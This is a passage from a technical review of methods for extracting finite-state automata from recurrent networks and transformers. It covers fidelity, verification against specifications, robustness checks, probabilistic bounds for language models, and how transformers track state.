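These conclusions hold for the games as the policies played them. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same images. A transition table for 380 states and 374 observations has 142,120 entries, and most probably remained empty. The minimization method that Koul and colleagues cite is for machines with missing transitions, and it can merge two states as long as no recorded transition contradicts the merger. The small Pong machine therefore describes what happens in recorded games, and its response to unfamiliar combinations of state and observation may be arbitrary.

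### When minimization hides the decisions

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the minimal machines hard to interpret. Minimization merges states without regard to what is happening in the game, so images from quite different situations in Pong can lead to the same state. Minimization can also make a policy appear to depend on observations more than it does. In one Boxing machine, each of the 1,274 original states had at most one possible successor. After minimization, the machine had 19 states, and in all of them the next state depended on the observation.

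Their remedy starts from the large machine and simplifies only its diagram. They replace each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow, unroll loops that the policy runs through only once per visit, and merge parallel arrows. The states that remain are decision points, where the observation determines what happens next. For one Bowling machine, only 5 of 630 states were decision points.

To see what a decision depends on, they take two images that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the images' codes. They then test whether the decision matters by removing one branch at a time, starting with the least visited, and sending the policy down the most frequent branch instead. If the score doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance, they leave the branch out.

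The simplified diagram of the Pong machine they describe in detail had a single decision point, which the policy reached once per round. The two images they compared at that point were almost identical. The ball started in a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate sequence of moves for each. Removing the extra branches left a fixed sequence of actions that still scored 21.

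The same happened in all seven Atari games studied, where pruning removed every decision point without lowering any score. In a deterministic game, the current image and the number of steps so far can each identify the current moment, so either may be enough to choose the action. This could reconcile the result with the earlier conclusion that the Pong policy needs observations but no memory. Pruning shows that the policy could do without its observations in these games, but it doesn't show that the policy ignores them. The original Pong policy did respond to the ball's position, even though this brought no benefit.

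The results were different for three control tasks with random variation:

| Task | Original machine: states, score | After pruning: states, score | Minimal machine: states, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 7, 500 | 4, 500 | 3, 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 12, −77.1 | 4, −80.7 | 3, −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426, 180.4 | 1,387, 172.2 | 41, 165 |

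The pruned CartPole machine's strategy is easy to read. While pushing the cart left, it switches to pushing right once the pole's velocity exceeds a threshold. For Lunar Lander, 184 of the original 195 decision points survived pruning, so the policy depends on its observations, but the machine is too large to summarise. Minimization also lowered the Lunar Lander score, and with a larger observation code it fell from 204.9 to 147. If minimization preserved the policy's behaviour in every situation, only chance could change the score. The missing transitions are a likely cause, since random variation in the task keeps producing situations that were not in the recorded runs.

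Danesh and colleagues had less success with Atari games that include randomness. Each playthrough produced many states that did not occur in the others. Either the codes were too fine-grained, or the policies had learned many separate action sequences that no small machine could summarise.

### Does the machine still describe the original network?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so the extracted machine describes the changed version. Koul and colleagues try to limit the difference by training the fine-tuned network to match the original's action probabilities rather than to win the game. They found this more stable than training it to choose the same action. But for the Atari games they report scores, not how often the two networks choose the same action, and two Pong policies can both score 21 with different moves.

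The evidence is strongest for Freeway and Bowling, where the policies needed no fine-tuning, so their original weights are unchanged and only the inserted codes are new. It is weakest for Breakout, where insertion reduced the score from 773 to 32 and fine-tuning restored it to only 423. Koul and colleagues traced the remaining loss to the rare situation in which a player has cleared the first board and has to press the fire button to continue. The original network pressed it, but the discrete one waited until the game timed out. The extracted machine therefore misses a behaviour that accounts for much of the original's score.

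A direct test would run the original network and the machine on the same observations and count how often their actions differ, with separate figures for rare situations such as a cleared board. It should also include games with a few random actions, because a machine built from identical games can match the network perfectly on those games and fail after the first deviation.

If people use the discrete network in place of the original, the extracted machine only has to match the discrete network. Software can then check the machine's properties, as long as no transitions are missing. In Breakout, switching to the discrete network would lower the score by almost half.

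## Can an extracted automaton be used to verify or test a network?

Software can prove that a DFA obeys a rule on strings of every length, which testing cannot do for a network. The rule, called a specification, is a DFA that accepts exactly the permitted strings. The software runs the extracted DFA and the specification side by side as a product automaton, whose states are pairs of one state from each. A pair is bad if the extracted DFA's state accepts and the specification's state rejects. Because there are finitely many pairs, a search from the start pair always ends. It either reaches a bad pair, in which case the path there spells out a forbidden string that the extracted DFA accepts, or proves that no such string exists.

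Take the three-state DFA for the running example and the specification "no three adjacent zeros", which needs four states. Only six of the twelve pairs are reachable:

| Machine state, zeros just read | Next pair on 0 | Next pair on 1 | Machine | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | B, one | A, none | accepts | permits |
| B, one | dead, two | A, none | accepts | permits |
| dead, two | dead, violated | dead, none | rejects | permits |
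| dead, none | dead, one | dead, none | rejects | permits |
| dead, one | dead, two | dead, none | rejects | permits |
| dead, violated | dead, violated | dead, violated | rejects | forbids |

In no row does the machine accept what the specification forbids, so the machine satisfies the specification.

The proof carries over to the network only if the machine accepts every string that the network accepts. If an extraction method returned the three-state DFA for the flawed network, which also accepts two adjacent zeros after ten or more ones, the result would be a false proof that the network never accepts adjacent zeros. The opposite mistake, in which the machine accepts a forbidden string that the network rejects, does less harm because running the network once on that string exposes it.

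### Using the specification during extraction

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check the specification while L* is still learning. Each round has up to four steps:

1. L* proposes a DFA.
2. A product check looks for a forbidden string that the DFA accepts.
3. If there is one, the network reads it. If the network accepts it too, the procedure has found a real error and stops. Otherwise the string is a counterexample to the DFA, and L* uses it to propose a better one.
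4. If the DFA accepts nothing forbidden, the procedure draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. L* uses any such string as a counterexample. If there is none, the procedure reports that the network satisfies the specification.

Suppose the specification for the flawed network is "no three adjacent zeros". L* first proposes the one-state DFA that accepts everything. The product check returns 000, the network rejects it, and L* builds the three-state DFA, which passes the product check. The network accepts and this DFA rejects only about one in 380,000 random strings of 50 symbols, so the procedure will probably report that the network meets the specification. That report would be correct, and L* would not have needed to build the 13-state DFA that matches the network exactly. With the stricter specification "no two adjacent zeros", the procedure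 would probably end with the same three-state DFA and wrongly report success.

A reported error is therefore certain, but a report of success means only that, with a chosen confidence, a random string has less than an ε chance of violating the specification. The procedure may also never stop if the network's language is not regular.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared their method with plain random testing and with extracting a DFA first and checking it afterwards. They trained 30 LSTMs on random DFAs with up to 30 states. To obtain specifications, they took the target DFAs and made some of the rejecting states accepting, which gave 138 cases. Each run had ten minutes:

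| Method | Cases with an error found | Average time | Average length of the string found | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random testing | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,063 |
| extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| property-directed | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest, but random testing found errors in 13 more cases. Full extraction did worst because it is meant to describe the whole network, including behaviour irrelevant to the specification. Its final DFAs had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

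The speed comparison is somewhat unfair to random testing. With an error and failure probability of 0.0005 each, the formula for random testing requires about 16.6 million strings before it can report success. All 138 runs together drew about 39 million, so at most two can have reached that number. A test that stops at the first violation needs only about 15,200 strings without one to give the same guarantee, and the property-directed method used a formula of this kind. Random testing with such a formula would have been much faster, though it might have found fewer errors.

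Short counterexamples are easier to interpret than long random strings, and the DFA can hint at the cause of an error by showing whether it is part of a pattern. For example, one network wrongly accepted abcee, and the DFA had a loop on abce. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every one of these strings. They then automated the test, counting a loop as faulty if the network misclassified more than 20 of the 100 strings, and found such a loop for 81 of the 109 errors.

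They also trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, which are chains of people who met in an order that could have spread an infection. The specification allowed any chain of people who had met, regardless of when. The property-directed method found an error in every network, in 0.41 seconds on average, and each DFA had only two states. Random testing took about as long, at 0.48 seconds. Every error the property-directed method found was a chain of two people, whereas the valid training chains had 5 to 15. These are real violations, but they may reflect how the networks handle unusually short inputs more than what the networks learned about contacts.

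### Learning only the violations

The on-the-fly method of Mayr and colleagues directly learns the set of violations, which are the strings that the network accepts but the specification forbids, without building a DFA for the network. It answers a membership query by running the network on the string and checking the string against the specification. If the network satisfies the specification, the set of violations is empty and its minimal DFA has a single rejecting state, however complicated the network is.

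A nonempty result proves that the network violates the specification, because L* marks a state as accepting only after a string leading to it has received a yes answer. The DFA then describes the error. For the flawed network and the rule against adjacent zeros, an exact result would accept the strings that have two zeros after ten or more ones and no other adjacent zeros. Some strings that the DFA accepts may be false alarms, since the DFA is only approximately correct. An empty result gives only statistical evidence that the network meets the specification, as *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, which introduced the method, makes clear.

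The specification can be any procedure that determines whether a given string is permitted, not only a DFA, so the method can check context-free rules, such as balanced brackets. It can also compare two networks by learning the set of strings on which they disagree.

But until the method finds a first violation, every answer is no, L* proposes the same empty DFA, and the search relies almost entirely on random strings. The property-directed method has an advantage here because its product check can suggest a forbidden string that random sampling would almost never produce.

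### Robustness to small changes

Another property to verify is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. For strings, however, a one-symbol edit can change the correct answer, so the test needs an oracle to determine whether it did. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang and colleagues propose a DFA as the oracle. They took strings of 200 symbols that a network classified correctly and tried every insertion, deletion or substitution of one symbol. A string failed if some edit changed the network's answer but not the DFA's.

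The tests covered five kinds of network on Tomita 3, 4 and 7. The other Tomita languages were left out because almost any single edit to a legal string makes it illegal. Second-order networks and a related design passed on every string. A simple recurrent network trained on Tomita 3 passed on only 4% of the legal strings, although it had learned short strings well. Every other result was at least 96%.

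These figures use the true DFA as the oracle. Wang and colleagues suggest using an extracted DFA when the true one is unknown, but this works only if the extracted DFA matches the target better than the network does. A DFA that reproduced the network exactly would change its answer whenever the network did, so every string would pass. With an extracted DFA as the oracle, the test instead measures the DFA's fidelity to the network, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

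A tester can avoid needing an oracle by stating in advance which changes to an input must not affect the network's output. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, note that the strings within a fixed number of edits of a regular set also form a regular set. A DFA can therefore describe all of these strings, and the property-directed method can search them for one that the network rejects.

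Ordinary DFAs do not suit sequences of measurements, because they cannot store a number and compare it with a later one. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts register automata, which have finitely many states and a few registers that store values they have read. For example, an automaton for rising share prices can store the last low and reject the sequence if the price later falls below it.

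The robustness check at a given sequence combines the register automaton with a second one that adds up the weight of each change to the sequence. Provably, only finitely many values need checking, so the problem becomes a search for the path with the lowest total weight that leads to a different answer. The result is exact for the automaton, even when the changes can lengthen the sequence without limit. For a fixed number of registers, the computation takes polynomial time.

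The network serves only to label sequences. If a change flips the automaton's answer, the network reads the changed sequence too. If its answer also flips, the procedure has found a real case of non-robustness. Otherwise the sequence becomes a new training example for the automaton. The table shows the outcomes for an LSTM and a transformer on each of 19 tasks:

| How the size of a change is measured | Robust | Not robust | Inconclusive |
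|---|---|---|---|
| difference in the last value | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| total difference over all values | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| number of values replaced | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| number of values inserted, deleted or replaced | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| dynamic time warping | 0 | 38 | 0 |

A "not robust" verdict is certain, but it doesn't always mean that the network is wrong. Dynamic time warping can match one value to several in a row, so the distance between 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 is zero. Only the first sequence is strictly increasing, so a perfect classifier of strictly increasing sequences has to give the two different answers.

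"Robust" describes the automaton, and Hong and colleagues point out that the network may still change its answer at a nearby sequence where the automaton does not. Their runs discarded 1,837 changes that flipped only the automaton's answer, so the two often differ near the sequences they check. For one round of validation, the settings give 95% confidence that an accepted automaton agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, but the procedure allows ten rounds, which reduces the guaranteed confidence to 50%. By their formula, adding about 460 samples per round to the 600 they used would restore the 95%. The accepted automata did agree with the networks on at least 95.2% of the samples.

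Other methods prove properties of the network itself, without an automaton. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for invariants that reduce the task to verifying a network without recurrence. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) presents a tool that certifies, for example, that noise does not change how a network classifies a recording of the word "stop". Such proofs don't depend on how closely an automaton matches the network, but they require the network's weights and usually a limit on input length. Checking an extracted automaton gives exact results for inputs of every length, but only about the automaton.

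### Unrolling a language model

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) obtain guaranteed bounds for a transformer by building a tree of possible outputs for each input instead of a compact automaton. They give every prefix a separate state and label each branch with the model's probability for the next token. Because they never merge states, every path they keep has exactly the probability that the model gives it.

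The full tree would be too large, so they discard tokens with a probability below 0.5%, prefixes with a probability below 0.01%, and everything beyond 20 steps. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability p that the remaining tree produces a complete output with a given property. If the discarded branches have total probability c, the model's true probability lies between p and p + c. It reaches the upper limit only if every discarded branch would lead to an output with the property.

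This interval can be wide. In the running example, the two-state PDFA ends the string with probability 0.2 at every step. Suppose the tree stops after strings of two symbols, and the property is that the string contains a zero. The complete strings 0, 01 and 10 have a total probability of 0.08 + 0.064 + 0.032 = 0.176, and the discarded strings have 0.512. The bounds are therefore 0.176 and 0.176 + 0.512 = 0.688, while the true probability is 0.667.

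Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. Each plan should start with an operation that gives the part its shape and end with any finishing operations. The model got every test plan right when trained on 15% or more of the data. These tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, whereas the tree also covers what the model could produce by sampling:

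| Share of data used for training | Test plans correct | Average probability discarded | Inputs with at least 90% guaranteed probability of a correctly ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 30% | 100% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 2.6% | 100% |

The last column gives lower bounds, so the low figure at 10% does not show that the model often orders operations wrongly. The tree kept no wrongly ordered plan at 10% or above, but the discarded branches may contain some. For the model trained on 70% of the data, the method only guarantees that their average probability is at most 2.6%. Any violation that the tree does contain is real. The most likely violation that Spieker and colleagues found for one input to the weakest model began with a grinding operation and had a probability of 0.35%.

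The bounds were much looser for a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings. The trees for the 200 prompts averaged 13,150 states and took about eight minutes each to build. For 110 prompts, the tree contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, complete strings accounted for 24.8% of the probability on average, and about two thirds of that was for invalid molecules. These figures cover only the branches that the search kept, and the model might produce valid molecules more often in the discarded branches.

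## Can automata be extracted from transformers, which carry no recurrent state?

Query learning needs only a network's outputs, so L* works on a transformer without change, as entrants to the TAYSIR competition showed. But methods that group hidden states, or use them to search for counterexamples, need something in the transformer to serve as a state.

### What can stand in for a state

A transformer assigns a vector to every position in the string and updates all the vectors together, layer by layer. In each layer, attention lets each position gather information from others, and a small feedforward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each position separately. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last position's final vector can depend on the whole prefix.

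A recurrent network keeps all it retains of a prefix in its hidden state, so if two prefixes produce the same hidden state, the network treats every continuation of them the same way. This doesn't hold for a transformer's final vector, which only has to determine the answer for the current prefix. A transformer that has learned the running example, the strings without adjacent zeros, accepts both 1 and 10 and could give them the same final vector. When another 0 arrives, the transformer can attend to the preceding symbol again, so it can still accept 10 and reject 100.

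A transformer may still produce the same outputs as a finite-state machine. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that every transformer meeting certain conditions is equivalent to a finite Mealy machine, whose output depends on the current symbol as well as the state. These machines are partially ordered, meaning that they never return to a state they have left. No such machine can recognise parity (whether the number of ones is odd), because it would have to switch back and forth between states at every 1.

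### A recurrent network that imitates the transformer

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, obtain states by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. Their transformers are mostly versions of BERT, which places a marker in front of the string and classifies it by the marker's final vector. The recurrent network, which uses a frozen copy of the transformer's output layer, learns to give the same answer as the transformer and to end in a hidden state close to that vector. They then extract a DFA from the recurrent network with the method of Weiss and colleagues, which combines L* with a partition of the hidden states.

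The table shows how often the transformer agrees with its target language, with the recurrent imitation, and with the extracted DFA:

| Language | Target | Imitation | Extracted DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
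| parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

Tomita 3 gives the best evidence of fidelity, because the extracted DFA matches the transformer more often than the target language does. The scores for languages that the transformer failed to learn are harder to judge. Zhang, Wei and Sun compare them with random guessing, but if a transformer accepts 76% of the test strings, a machine that accepts every string would score 76%.

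On parity, L* queried only the imitation, which agreed with the transformer on half the strings, yet the DFA agreed with the transformer on nearly all of them. The DFA and the imitation must therefore disagree on at least 49.7% of the strings, so the DFA cannot be a good description of the imitation. This could have happened if the transformer gave almost every string the same answer and the extraction stopped at a trivial DFA.

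Training to match the transformer's vectors as well as its answers improved agreement. Without vector matching, agreement fell from 97.3% to 92.6% on Tomita 3 and from 76.0% to 51.0% on Tomita 6.

For languages that the transformers learned poorly, the DFAs had around 30 states. Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the simpler pattern. But L* also builds large DFAs from badly trained recurrent networks, so the size alone is weak evidence about transformers.

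### Reading states just before the output

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that this procedure partitions the hidden states of the imitation, so the DFA's states correspond to regions in the recurrent network, not the transformer. They also consider the imitation unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must already compute the state the DFA would reach. It does so from the whole string instead of from the previous state.

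Because transformers carry no recurrent state, Adriaensen and Maene use the activations just before the output layer as the hidden state. A single simple layer turns these activations into the output, as in the recurrent networks that Weiss and colleagues studied, and the same method can partition the activations. Adriaensen and Maene also extend L* to Moore machines by filling its observation table with output labels instead of accept-or-reject answers. This extension covers several training tasks. In the running example, a transformer could learn to name the state, to accept or reject, or to list what may come next. The last task has 2³ = 8 possible labels, because each of the two symbols and the end of the string may or may not be allowed.

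Their objection is sound, but their own choice also has a weakness. A transformer that only accepts or rejects may give the strings 1 and 10 the same final vector even though they lead to different states. No partition can then separate them. L* can still find the right machine, because it separates states using the transformer's outputs, but the partition no longer helps it find counterexamples. In their main experiment, the transformers had to output the state, which forces different states to have different vectors.

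That experiment used one-layer transformers, three for each language. Each trained on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols and faced 1,000 test strings of 100 symbols. Extraction had 30 seconds. The percentages are averages for the last ten positions of the test strings:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Agreement of machine and transformer | Runs that returned the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| only ones | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
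| 01 repeated any number of times | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| nested pairs of 0 and 1, depth up to 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| moves along a line of three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| strings that start with a 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

The method recovers the target where the transformer has learned it. But a machine identical to the target reproduces none of the transformer's errors, so the two percentages always match in that case, as they do for the line of three squares.

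A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the extracted machines are faithful to the transformers. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. Such strings never enter a dead state, so the training data contained no examples of one. For "only ones", the transformer's accuracy on a test set that included illegal strings fell to 0%, but the extracted machine matched the transformer 100% of the time. The target machine would have matched it 0% of the time, so here the method described what the transformer had learned.

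The machines extracted for "only ones", "01 repeated" and "starts with a 1" matched the targets except that they lacked the dead states. For nested pairs, all three extractions ran out of time, and agreement was only 62.1%. Parity and the line languages have no dead state, and their results hardly changed.

A next-symbol predictor used as an acceptor rejects a string at the first illegal symbol, so its later predictions don't matter and a missing dead state can go unnoticed. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a transformer can therefore get a perfect score on whole strings even if it has learned a different language.

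### The right parity machine for the wrong transformer

The parity transformers were no better than chance near the end of the test strings and made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Yet two of the three extractions returned the correct two-state parity machine, each in less than a quarter of a second.

The search for counterexamples caused this. It starts with the shortest strings and stops when it reaches no new regions. With two states, it can stop after a few short strings, which the transformer still labels correctly. Adriaensen and Maene say only in general terms that they expect to recover the target if the transformer is correct beyond the lengths the search checks. For parity, that condition is too weak to ensure that the extracted machine describes the transformer on long strings.

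The third extraction ran out of time and returned a large machine. In the other two runs, agreement necessarily equals accuracy, so the third run accounts for the whole difference between the averages of 49.6% and 45.8%. The large machine must therefore have matched its transformer about 11 percentage points more often than the parity machine would have.

A few random strings of 100 symbols would almost certainly have exposed the false results. Random strings did badly on balanced parentheses because the errors there required deep nesting, but here the errors require only length, and random strings are easy to make long. An extraction that uses both kinds of search would catch both kinds of error.

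Parity is known to be hard for transformers. Adriaensen and Maene cite a proof that transformers can represent it, but also several experiments in which training failed to find a solution. In the keynote lecture *Understanding Transformers through the Lens of Logic and Automata*, Lin (2026) says that logic and automata theory have helped explain why transformers have difficulty with parity and with state tracking in general.

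### Finding the final state without visiting the others

A transformer could imitate a DFA by making one transition per layer, but a string of 100 symbols would then need 100 layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies shortcuts, which are solutions where the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

The main idea is to combine transitions before knowing the state to which they apply. Each piece of a string acts as a function that gives the final state for every possible starting state. In the running example, these functions are:

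| Piece of string | Starting in A | Starting in B | Starting in the dead state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | dead | dead |
| 1 | A | A | dead |
| 01 | A | dead | dead |
| 10 | B | B | dead |
| 0110 | B | dead | dead |

To process 0110, one layer combines neighbouring symbols into 01 and 10, and the next combines these two pieces. The resulting function sends the start state A to B, so the string is legal. Each layer doubles the length of the pieces, so about ten layers are enough for 1,000 symbols. The intermediate vectors encode such functions from states to states, not the states that a DFA would pass through.

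Liu and colleagues prove that this approach works for every finite automaton. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a version for low-precision transformers that uses r + 2 layers for strings of up to 2^r − 1 symbols. Twelve layers are therefore enough for strings of up to 1,023 symbols.

Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can count the ones at all positions in parallel and the MLP can then determine whether the count is odd. A fixed number of layers, whatever the input length, is enough for any automaton built from simple memory units and counters that wrap around. The main exceptions involve rearrangements of five or more objects. A fixed number of layers cannot handle these at every length unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and most researchers believe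 they are not.

Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained in the ordinary way learn shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, but that these shortcuts often fail on input lengths not seen in training. Adriaensen and Maene's parity transformers must also have used some shortcut, since a single layer cannot simulate an automaton step by step. A DFA extracted from such a transformer can match its answers, but the DFA's transitions do not correspond to successive steps of the transformer's computation.

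### Two ways to compose permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for shortcuts inside trained language models. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to read up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and predict the resulting order after each one. A DFA for this task needs one state per possible order, or six states for three objects and 120 for five.

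In their main test, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model, and overwrote one layer's vectors for a stretch at the start with the vectors from the original sequence. If this restored the original answer, the model still needed information from that stretch at that layer. The stretch that the model no longer needed grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer doubles the length of the pieces. Step-by-step simulation would have moved the necessary information forward by only one position per layer.

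The models used this doubling in two ways. Some composed complete permutations. Others first determined a permutation's parity, which is even or odd depending on the number of swaps needed to produce it, and used doubling only for the remaining information. Three findings support the distinction, besides the models' errors:

- **Interventions.** In models that computed parity first, the exponential pattern appeared only when the original and changed sequences led to orders of the same parity. If the parities differed, the relevant information moved within a few early layers.
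- **Attention.** In one such model for three objects, an attention head favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure in a model that composed complete permutations was about 3%.
- **Linear classifiers.** A classifier could read the parity from early layers of these models. In models that composed complete permutations, it could do so only at the last layer, if at all.

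The architecture and initial weights had the most influence on which mechanism a model learned, but the order of the training data was sometimes enough to change it. Training a model on parity first reliably made it compute parity first afterwards.

Extraction would return the same DFA for both kinds of model on sequences they handle correctly, so the DFA could not reveal which mechanism a model uses. Errors on longer sequences could reveal it, because models that compute parity first keep getting the parity right after they start getting the order wrong, while the other models start getting both wrong at the same length. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for the two mechanisms.

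### Writing down every state

A transformer can also write its intermediate states as text, a technique called chain of thought. It reads the whole input, then writes the state after the first symbol, the state after the second, and so on. Each new state can depend on the last one written, which provides the recurrence that the architecture lacks.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-style models this way on three automata with 60 states and 60 input symbols, one of which contains the even permutations of five objects. To find the parts responsible, they replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP at a time with its activation on an input that leads to a different state. The MLPs mattered most, and the last one alone contributed 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

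They then examined individual MLP neurons. Of the 3,600 pairs of current state and input symbol, 60 lead to any given next state. For each neuron, the researchers took the 60 pairs to which it contributed most and counted how many led to the same next state. By this test, they could assign 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a state. But the threshold was low, since a neuron needed only 12 matching pairs out of 60, compared with about one expected by chance. Only 15.5% of the neurons matched on all 60 pairs.

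They also compared the sets of active neurons for different inputs. The sets were nearly identical when two inputs led to the same state and almost entirely different otherwise. These two measures resemble the compression and distinction tests of Vafa and colleagues, but compare active neurons instead of permitted continuations.

Wrong written states earlier in the text hardly affected the next prediction, but if the most recent state was wrong, accuracy fell to 1.7%. This is behavioural evidence that the model acts like an automaton, whose next state depends only on the current state and symbol. In these automata, two different states never lead to the same next state on the same symbol, so a wrong current state always leads to a wrong next one.

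Training on examples with such errors raised accuracy after a wrong state from 1.7% to 89.6%. The model had learned to recover the correct state from its activations at the previous step, so the written state alone no longer determined what it did next. When the researchers blocked access to the previous step's position in the last layer, a classifier could no longer read the correct next state from the model.

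The transformers' behavior also depended on sequence length in a way that a DFA's does not. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 20 symbols had an accuracy of 99% at length 20, 87% at length 22, 24% at length 24 and zero at length 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths. A DFA built from the transformer's 3,600 transitions on short inputs would still solve the task at length 30, so it would mispredict the transformer's output on every sequence of that length.

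### Clusters in an untrained transformer

Kolen found that the hidden states of recurrent networks can form clusters before training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests for the same problem in transformers. The study has changed substantially since it first appeared in May 2026. It has one author and is small, using two-layer models and five random seeds per condition.

The training sequences come from hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. At each step, the current state emits a symbol and the process then moves to another state, both at random with fixed probabilities. X varies how clearly the symbols reveal the state. In the easy condition, three of the four states each have a characteristic symbol that they emit 72% to 78% of the time. In the hard condition, all the states emit similar symbols.

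X grouped the transformer's activations into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the true states, and counted the transitions between them. The error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and recovered transition probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match:

| Condition | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Trained, with cluster labels shuffled |
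|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy condition, where extraction looked most successful, an untrained transformer with random weights gave almost the same result as the trained one, so the recovered transitions are no evidence that the transformer learned them. This is probably because even an untrained transformer's activations reflect recent symbols, which nearly determine the state in this condition. Training made a clear difference only in the medium condition. In the hard condition, the clusters were no better than shuffled labels.

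These results were also obtained with information that a real application would lack, since k-means received the true number of states and X used the true states to label the clusters.

X also swapped activations between sequences. In the easy condition, replacing an activation with one from another cluster changed the trained transformer's prediction by 0.236 on average, compared with 0.009 for one from the same cluster. The difference shrank to 0.072 in the medium condition and 0.002 in the hard one. The clusters in the easy condition therefore affect the output, even though their transitions can be recovered without training.

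Swaps of this kind need careful interpretation because replacing a whole activation can transfer several properties at once, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) swaps activations between inputs that differ in only one earlier symbol, but notes that other information in the activation may still change.

The activations in X's experiment appear to come from after the last layer. If so, no later layer takes them as input, and swapping one activation for another just produces the new activation's prediction. The test then shows that activations in the same cluster give similar predictions, but not that the transformer uses the clusters to update a state. Testing that would require swapping activations in an earlier layer and checking whether predictions at later positions change as the transition table implies.

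## Can extraction help to interpret large language models?

Formally, every large language model is already a finite automaton. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a model with a limited context is equivalent to a finite-state machine with one state per possible context. For each new token, the machine drops the oldest token from its state and appends the new one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly that of GPT-2, a context of only ten tokens gives about 10^47 states. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the machine is too large to write down or minimise.

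### Four obstacles

L* extends the prefix of every state by every symbol in the vocabulary. With 100 states, that makes 200 extended prefixes for a vocabulary of two symbols and five million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each extended prefix needs at least one run of the model.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the same text can correspond to several token sequences. In GPT-2, "medicine" is a single token if a space precedes it, but without the space it becomes "med", "ic" and "ine". The probability a researcher measures for a text therefore depends on which token sequence they query, unless they add up the probabilities of all the sequences.

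To keep track of distant context, a DFA needs a separate state for each combination of details that may matter later. If a story starts with 20 independent yes-or-no details, such as whether a door was locked, and any of them may matter at the end, the DFA needs 1,048,576 states to track these details alone.

Companies that sell access to their models usually return text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but no hidden states. This rules out methods that cluster hidden states and leaves query learning, which needs many queries.

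### GPT-2 under a grammar

In *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (2024), Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues avoid most of these obstacles by restricting what the model may write. They run GPT-2 together with a small automaton that determines which symbols are legal at each step. A symbol can be a whole phrase, such as "was trained in", and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A sampling rule can restrict the choice further, for example to the two most likely symbols. The learner then extracts a PDFA from this combination.

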